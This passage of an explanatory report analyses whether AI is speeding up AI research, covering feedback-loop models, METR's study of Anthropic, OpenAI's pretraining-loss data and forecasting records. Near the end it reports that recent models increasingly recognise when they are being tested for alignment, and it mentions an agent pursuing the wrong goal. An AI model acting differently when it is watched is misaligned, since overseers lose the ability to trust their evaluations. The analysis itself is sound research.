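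(return to research) × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1.

The *return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They assumed that efficiency and inputs both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. They measured capability with Epoch's capabilities index, which rises by about 6.5 units when training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and assumed that algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They had almost no evidence for how much a one-unit rise in the index increases the productivity of AI research, so they calculated how large the increase must be for acceleration to sustain itself. The answer is at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

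One unit is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by about 14 units a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, if each unit made research 15% more productive, research productivity would increase sevenfold every year.

They roughly estimate the actual effect at 9%. The index rose by 16 units between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made programmers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 units is about 9% per unit, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. The product of the three numbers is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or just under 0.6, so the loop had a little over half the strength it needed.

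Cunningham and colleagues conclude that self-sustaining acceleration is not happening yet but could begin soon, because the effect of each unit seems to be growing. The 9% estimate is an average, so the gain per unit could have recently risen above 15%. For example, if productivity doubled over the first 12 units and doubled again over the last four, the gain per unit would have been about 6% in the first period and 19% in the second.

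The other inputs are just as uncertain. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Thomas Kwa argued in one of METR's *Notes* that Anthropic's figures on merged code plausibly imply that coding agents give individual researchers more than a twofold gain. A twofold gain over 16 units would be only about 4% per unit. Even an accurate figure for researchers would overstate the effect on research as a whole, which also depends on experiments.

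The threshold also depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency and research inputs grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when improvements made after pretraining are included. If research inputs still tripled each year, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7%, below the estimate of 9%. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs as a whole were growing sixfold a year while efficiency tripled, the threshold would rise to about 25%.

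Changing one disputed input is therefore enough to reverse the conclusion. In a METR note (2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, who co-wrote the paper, described the calibration as "very loose" and "a first draft", and said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The calibration is most useful for showing which numbers companies would need to publish, such as the shares of research spending that go to staff, experiments and AI agents.

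### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a closely related condition by a different route. His measure resembles the reproduction number of a disease, which tells epidemiologists whether each infection causes more than one new infection. It is

R = χa/σ.

Here *a* is how strongly a gain in capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ (chi) is the share of that effect that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle if R is greater than 1, and its effects die away if R is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues' condition can be put in the same form, as the strength of the capability loop divided by 1 minus the strength of the direct loop. In the earlier example, this ratio was 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, and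 doubling the usefulness of models raised it to 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14.

R can rise above 1 and then fall again. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, *a* stays at 3. At the start, χ is 0.5 and σ is 2, so R is 0.75. A fifth of the way to the limit of the current research approach, χ has risen to 0.88 and σ to 2.5, so R is about 1.06. Halfway to the limit, almost every gain survives, but σ has reached 4 and R is back to about 0.75. The brief period above 1 still helps AI reach the halfway point, which Burtsev uses to mark artificial general intelligence, in 13 years instead of the 24 it would take without feedback. He chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to make a forecast.

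Fast progress doesn't prove that R is above 1. In Burtsev's model, a company that spends more on ordinary research moves faster without changing R. Conversely, when R has just passed 1, progress may look no different from a good year of ordinary research. The length of the development cycle also limits the speed of any takeoff, because an improvement can be multiplied by R at most once per cycle, however much research the company does in between.

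Human review can lower χ, because when a company's agents propose more changes than its staff can examine, the rest have to wait. Slow review can therefore keep R below 1. A company that dropped review might push R above 1 just as it stopped checking its agents' work. But R might also stay below 1, because untested changes can make the next model worse.

R can also be above 1 for an industry when it is below 1 for every company in it. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.8 on their own, and each gains 0.3 from the other's discoveries through published papers, shared software and staff who change jobs. Improvements then grow by a factor of 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 per cycle. A regulator who examined each company separately would conclude that neither could sustain an acceleration.

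### Other estimates of the return to research

Under full automation, the outcome depends on whether the return to research, λ/β, is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) compared his estimate with earlier ones by Ege Erdil and colleagues, who studied chess programs; Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, who studied computer vision; and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied both vision and language models.

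| Estimate | Field | Central value | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one range lies entirely above it. Chan and colleagues calculated that if returns stayed at the average Ho and Whitfill found across three fields, and no bottleneck appeared, each doubling of software quality would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took four and a half months, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

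They also explain why the estimates could be wrong in either direction. Computing power grew rapidly throughout the period studied, so some of the gains credited to better software may have come from bigger computers, which would make the true return lower than estimated. But most studies leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise the estimate. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who published papers, which can miss contributors in neighbouring fields.

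Tadepalli objects to the standard model mainly because it treats researchers as interchangeable. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much research AI can do per chip on tasks it has already mastered, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Improving efficiency alone would add more and more automated researchers, but their progress would still depend on people finishing the remaining tasks, while improving capability alone would spread the same chips over more and more tasks. In his model, acceleration sustains itself only if the returns on both are above 1.

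He estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. When he varied the inputs across the published evidence, both were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which may be the most serious bottleneck, and it assumes that people always keep some of the research tasks.

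His result is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion because they estimated whether the loop is strong enough now, while he asked whether it would eventually become strong enough if recent trends continued. In his simulations, the answer depends mostly on how quickly the cost of running AI at a given level of performance falls. Acceleration sustained itself in 85% of the simulations where this rate was in the fastest fifth of values, and in none where it was in the slowest fifth. Published estimates of the rate differ by a factor of about ten.

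## How well the pace of self-improving AI can be measured and forecast

Economic models can't show how fast AI will improve itself without data that only the leading companies have. In November 2026, two of them released some of that data. Anthropic let METR study its research from the inside, and OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text. Both sets of figures show progress speeding up, but people disagree about how much it has sped up and whether AI is the reason.

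### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, together doing about as much work as two and a half full-time employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the researchers held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

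The main measure was Anthropic's own version of Epoch's capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen at about 1.9 times the rate of the previous nineteen months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), by a pseudonymous commenter who redrew METR's chart, puts the new rate at about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate was about 15.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficulty varies across the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. For example, suppose that a benchmark has 100 problems and that models from three successive years solve 50, 70 and 85 of them. If the problems get harder in equal steps, progress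 slowed, because the first gain was 20 steps and the second was 15. If the steps among the hardest 30 problems are twice as large, the same scores mean that progress accelerated, because the second gain equals 30 of the smaller steps.

The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

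Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting acceleration, because they continue along the steeper trend line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and no lasting change in speed. dprkay found that a jump combined with a moderately steeper line, at 1.63 times the old slope, also fits the points quite well.

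Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 without AI. On these figures, AI was making progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been.

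Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR said it found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster, which is plausible, since they would help explain how one company doubled its pace. As a result, the public has a measurement of the speed but only an expert opinion about the cause.

This uncertainty matters in practice because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at twice the fastest research pace the company sustained before AI contributed much. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)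 agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If reasonable methods give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, people will always be able to dispute whether the pace has reached two.

### From doubled progress to tenfold faster researchers

Twice the progress may require much more than twice the help. In a personal essay published the day after METR's study, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated how much AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers. She works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the redacted evidence. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

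1. Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, and AI is the main reason.
2. Capability depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. The growth of training compute has not sped up, so efficiency has to supply all the extra progress. If the two contributed equally before, efficiency must now improve three times as fast, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If efficiency contributed two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three, to allow for doubt about the first step.
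3. Finding more efficient methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments, and the two matter equally. The rate of discovery is then proportional to the square root of labour. Doubling it takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
4. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to sustain it keeps growing. After several months at the new pace, the figure is perhaps ten.

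Cotra uses "ten times the labour" to mean that researchers get as much done as if they had ten days for every day that passes, not that each has gained nine assistants. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a speedup of four as the point at which Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having employees who worked four hours in every hour without it. The post calls it very unlikely that AI was helping even that much.

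The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends heavily on the inputs. If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, the second step gives about 2.1 and the third about 4.6. If Anthropic's true speedup is 1.4, the third step gives 2.4. Weighting labour and experiments equally is also a simplification, in what Cotra calls "a very simple" model. If labour counted for 70% of discovery, a range of two to three would need only 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour. If it counted for a third, the same range would need 8 to 27 times the labour.

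Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report an about 12-fold speedup from internal models. The figure comes from informal polls in which employees voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. In an earlier review of Anthropic's risk reporting, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because it was small and people find it difficult to answer such questions accurately. Employees may also save hours on tasks that weren't holding up the research.

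Cotra's estimate gives only limited support to her essay's subtitle, which suggests that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. A tenfold gain over 29 index points is about 8% a point, but Cunningham and colleagues calculated that acceleration needs roughly 15% a point to sustain itself. The gain per point would be even lower if AI was already useful in October 2025, though a recent surge could make it higher now. The 15% figure is also very uncertain.

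*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) separates two conclusions that readers had drawn from the study. Davidson thinks the study is strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, because AI is better at research than he had realized and is improving faster. He considers it only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. The pace of progress has roughly doubled even though computing power has not grown any faster, which contradicts the view that extra labour achieves nothing unless computing power grows with it. But a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, mentions that METR found no bottleneck at Anthropic, though Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding. Davidson expects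 full automation to make progress two or three times faster even without sustained acceleration, and he thinks society could not handle that.

### Whether Anthropic was catching up

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's models may have begun improving faster in late 2025 because the company adopted large-scale training in reasoning later than OpenAI did, and that AI assistance played little or no part. The highest scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. That acceleration came from OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount, but not until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, at different times, and the field did not reach four times its original pace. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents,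 which were not good enough to help much in 2024.

Epoch AI found that three of the four measures it studied accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index based on a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning had not focused on such conditions. This makes nostalgebraist's reading more believable, because it shows that a new training method can change the slope on most tests without any help from AI researchers.

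Growth figures for a whole industry can mislead in a similar way. Todd observed in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Suppose one company grows 3.5-fold a year and another, starting with a twentieth of its revenue, grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 3.8-fold in the first year, 4.3-fold in the second and 5.4-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed. The highest score on an index can also start rising faster when one company overtakes another, even if neither is improving faster than before.

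METR and nostalgebraist both give factors other than AI a large role in late 2025, but they disagree about what has kept progress fast since then. The internal models are evidence against a single jump but not against nostalgebraist's account, because OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 also lasted. Anthropic's researchers had no consensus. Of those METR quoted, one favoured a factor other than AI, which Anthropic redacted, and two named hiring as a major cause. METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, which is a reason to give its view more weight, but the public figures alone fit both accounts.

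dprkay suggests a compromise, in which Anthropic was improving about 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. A recent change of this kind would be more worrying than a steady doubling, because the slope itself would be rising. With so few models and such wide margins of error, nobody can yet tell.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The other new set of figures tracks pretraining loss, which is measured on a base model before reinforcement learning begins, so late adoption of reasoning training can't explain them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers' various methods are mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from learning to predict text. He therefore wants companies to track pretraining loss, which he calls log-perplexity, and use it as one basis for shared safety standards.

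OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

These numbers look small because the scale is logarithmic. With natural logarithms, a fall of 0.022 multiplies the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next piece of text by about 1.02, and a fall of 0.156 multiplies it by about 1.17. A model that typically gave the correct piece a 40% chance would rise to 41% after a year at the old rate and to 47% after a year at the new one. At the new rate, OpenAI makes as much progress in less than seven months as it would have made in four years at the old rate.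 A slowdown might have seemed more likely, since loss usually gets harder to reduce as it falls. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures as rare evidence from inside a company that pretraining was still producing gains.

AI assistance could have caused the change, but so could a backlog of discoveries that OpenAI applied all at once. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research coming together. Many people also believed that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years before that. On this account, the company solved its scaling problem, applied the discoveries its researchers had made in the meantime, and trained several larger models in quick succession. The old slope would then understate the underlying rate of progress,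 and the new one would overstate it. gw doesn't insist that this happened, but thinks anyone who credits AI with the change should first have to rule it out.

That seems right, because the steep line covers only about half a year, which is too short to distinguish a lasting change from a burst of catching up. Four years at the old rate and half a year at the new one add up to a fall of about 0.166, an average of 0.037 a year. If gw is right, loss should soon fall at closer to that pace, although newly available computing power could keep it falling faster for a while.

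Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the speed-up is less clear than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss had been fairly flat, while Anthropic's had kept falling. One would expect this difference from gw's explanation, because a company without a backlog has less to catch up on. Techkoll also reports that METR now puts OpenAI's acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

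The two companies' losses are not directly comparable. The companies used different texts, and Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide words into more pieces. Suppose two models each give a word a one-in-four chance. If the first treats the word as a single piece, its loss is −ln ¼, or about 1.39. If the second treats it as two pieces and gives each a one-in-two chance, its average loss per piece is only about 0.69, even though both models predicted the word equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of letters instead of pieces would remove this problem.

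OpenAI's choice of text is another limitation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training methods and public data from different years between 2019 and 2025 and tested the resulting models. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The study was small, but it suggests that training data matters a great deal. A company that trained its models on more code like its own would get a lower loss on that code, but the models might not improve as much at medicine or law.

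### What loss leaves out

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 was far more capable than GPT-4o, yet the two had roughly the same pretraining loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Epoch's index has recently risen by about 14 points a year. If these scores are on that scale, as they appear to be, the 22-point gap is about a year and a half of progress that pretraining loss did not reflect.

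Anthropic's chief scientist used this weakness in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his reply to Pachocki (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but less suitable as the basis for a limit on development. Lorica summarizes two of the problems. If companies agreed not to go below a certain loss, they would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also spend the waiting time finding better training methods, then move very quickly once the limit was lifted.

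According to Techkoll, METR researchers found that neither Epoch's index nor METR's own showed a break in trend like the one in OpenAI's loss. In a note of 5 December, the researchers proposed that models also differ in how well they use extra writing before they answer. A model that reasons more effectively at length can score higher on benchmarks even if its loss hardly changes, while a model with a much lower loss may improve less than expected if it uses the extra text poorly. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the comparison between GPT-4o and o3.

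AI assistance could therefore explain both accelerations by itself, while explaining them without it requires two causes: late reasoning training at Anthropic and a backlog at OpenAI. This favours the AI explanation only slightly, because there is some evidence for each of the other two.

### How forecasts have fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of predictions in an essay titled *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted that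 models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

Specialists in measuring AI also underestimated how much it would speed up progress. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who helped Cotra with her calculations, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

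It is reasonable to correct for this by moving forecasts somewhat earlier, but the errors in Todd's review are not independent. A single surprise, such as how well reinforcement learning worked, could have made all of these forecasts too low at once, so 18 months of errors may provide only a few independent pieces of evidence. Over a longer period the errors go both ways. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and Moravec's forecast of universal robots by 2010 were both too early.

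A forecast can also look much worse than it is, because benchmark scores usually follow an S-shaped curve that is steepest in the middle, where a small error in timing produces a large error in score. Going from 32% to 94% multiplies the odds of solving a problem by about 33, which is roughly five doublings. If the odds double every two months, the rise takes about ten months. Todd's forecast of FrontierMath, which missed the score by 62 points, may therefore have been off by only a year or so.

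Forecasters disagree most about when AI will do nearly all AI research. In February 2026, a note on METR's website described a simple model that predicted 99% automation around 2032. By November, Todd was extrapolating from Anthropic's internal figures and found near-full automation plausible by the end of 2027. The difference reflects new data as well as different methods, but it suggests that planning around a single date is unwise.

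### Why averages do not predict particular abilities

Even a perfect forecast of the next model's average loss would leave people unsure what it could do. Researchers can often predict a large model's loss from much smaller models, but they have had less success predicting particular skills. Pachocki, in a passage that Davidmanheim quotes, expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be, and warns that developers may not be testing for them today.

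One reason AI abilities can seem to appear suddenly is that many useful tasks require a long chain of steps. Suppose a hacking attempt takes 20 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds in about 1% of attempts. At 95% a step it succeeds in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. The skill at each step improves smoothly, but an observer who counts only completed attacks sees almost none at first, then finds a dangerous ability a generation or two of models later. Recording how far each attempt gets would give some warning.

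Loss is also unaffected by how a model divides its probability among wrong answers. Suppose a question has three options and a model gives the correct one a 40% chance. The model's top choice is right if the wrong options get 35% and 25%, but wrong if they get 50% and 10%. The loss is the same in both cases because it depends only on the 40%.

dprkay suspects that capabilities indices may tend to produce straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can do, and developers train models in response to the benchmarks. A smooth index might then partly reflect how people choose tests. It would be a poor guide to abilities that nobody had thought to test, which are the ones most likely to catch supervisors unprepared.

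### Speed and conduct

People could forecast next year's index score to the nearest point and still not know whether the model would obey its instructions. Two models with the same score may have learned different goals. One game-playing agent, for example, ran past the coin it had been trained to collect. The pace of progress determines how long supervisors have to examine a model before its successor arrives, but they need separate evidence about how models behave to know what they will find.

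Evidence about how AI systems will act may get worse as models improve. Pachocki expects the main methods of auditing alignment to degrade further, and models to become more aware of when people are testing or training them. In a November note listed by METR, researchers had AI investigators explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap. A base model's loss on a fixed text is much harder to distort in this way. People may therefore measure the speed of progress more and more precisely while knowing less about how the resulting systems will act.

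Speed still affects how much harm a given kind of misconduct does. Suppose an agent breaks a serious rule once in every 1,000 tasks. If the next model breaks it half as often but its owner runs ten times as many tasks, there will be five times as many violations. A company that reported only the rate would show an improvement in safety and leave out the increase in violations.

### Data that would decide between the explanations

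The companies already have much of the evidence that would show whether AI caused the recent acceleration. The most useful data would be:

- **Capability scores for every large model at each company**, dated from when employees first used it. OpenAI had its reasoning speedup in 2024. If AI assistance is now the main cause, its scores should accelerate a second time, whereas nostalgebraist's account gives no reason to expect this.
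- **The amount of reinforcement learning behind each Anthropic model.** If it rose sharply in late 2025 and scores turned upward at the same point, nostalgebraist's explanation would become much more likely.
- **Pretraining loss through 2027, with the computing power used for each model.** A return to something like the average since 2022 would support gw. A rate that stayed at 0.156 or increased, without an unusual rise in computing power, would be hard to explain by a backlog.
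- **Loss on one shared text for all companies**, counted per letter and covering several subjects. This would show whether OpenAI's models had improved at prediction in general or mainly at its own code.
- **The evidence that Anthropic redacted**, at least for a second team of outside experts. Mowshowitz goes further and supports a proposal that Congress should subpoena it.

All of these would leave some room for argument, because many things change at an AI company in a year. An experiment would be more convincing. Anthropic could choose 20 research projects at random, give half of them only the models it had in early 2025, and compare what the two groups achieved in two months. The company would lose some work, and it would have to judge the results without knowing which group had produced them. But if AI really makes researchers anywhere near ten times faster, 20 projects should be enough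 to show it.
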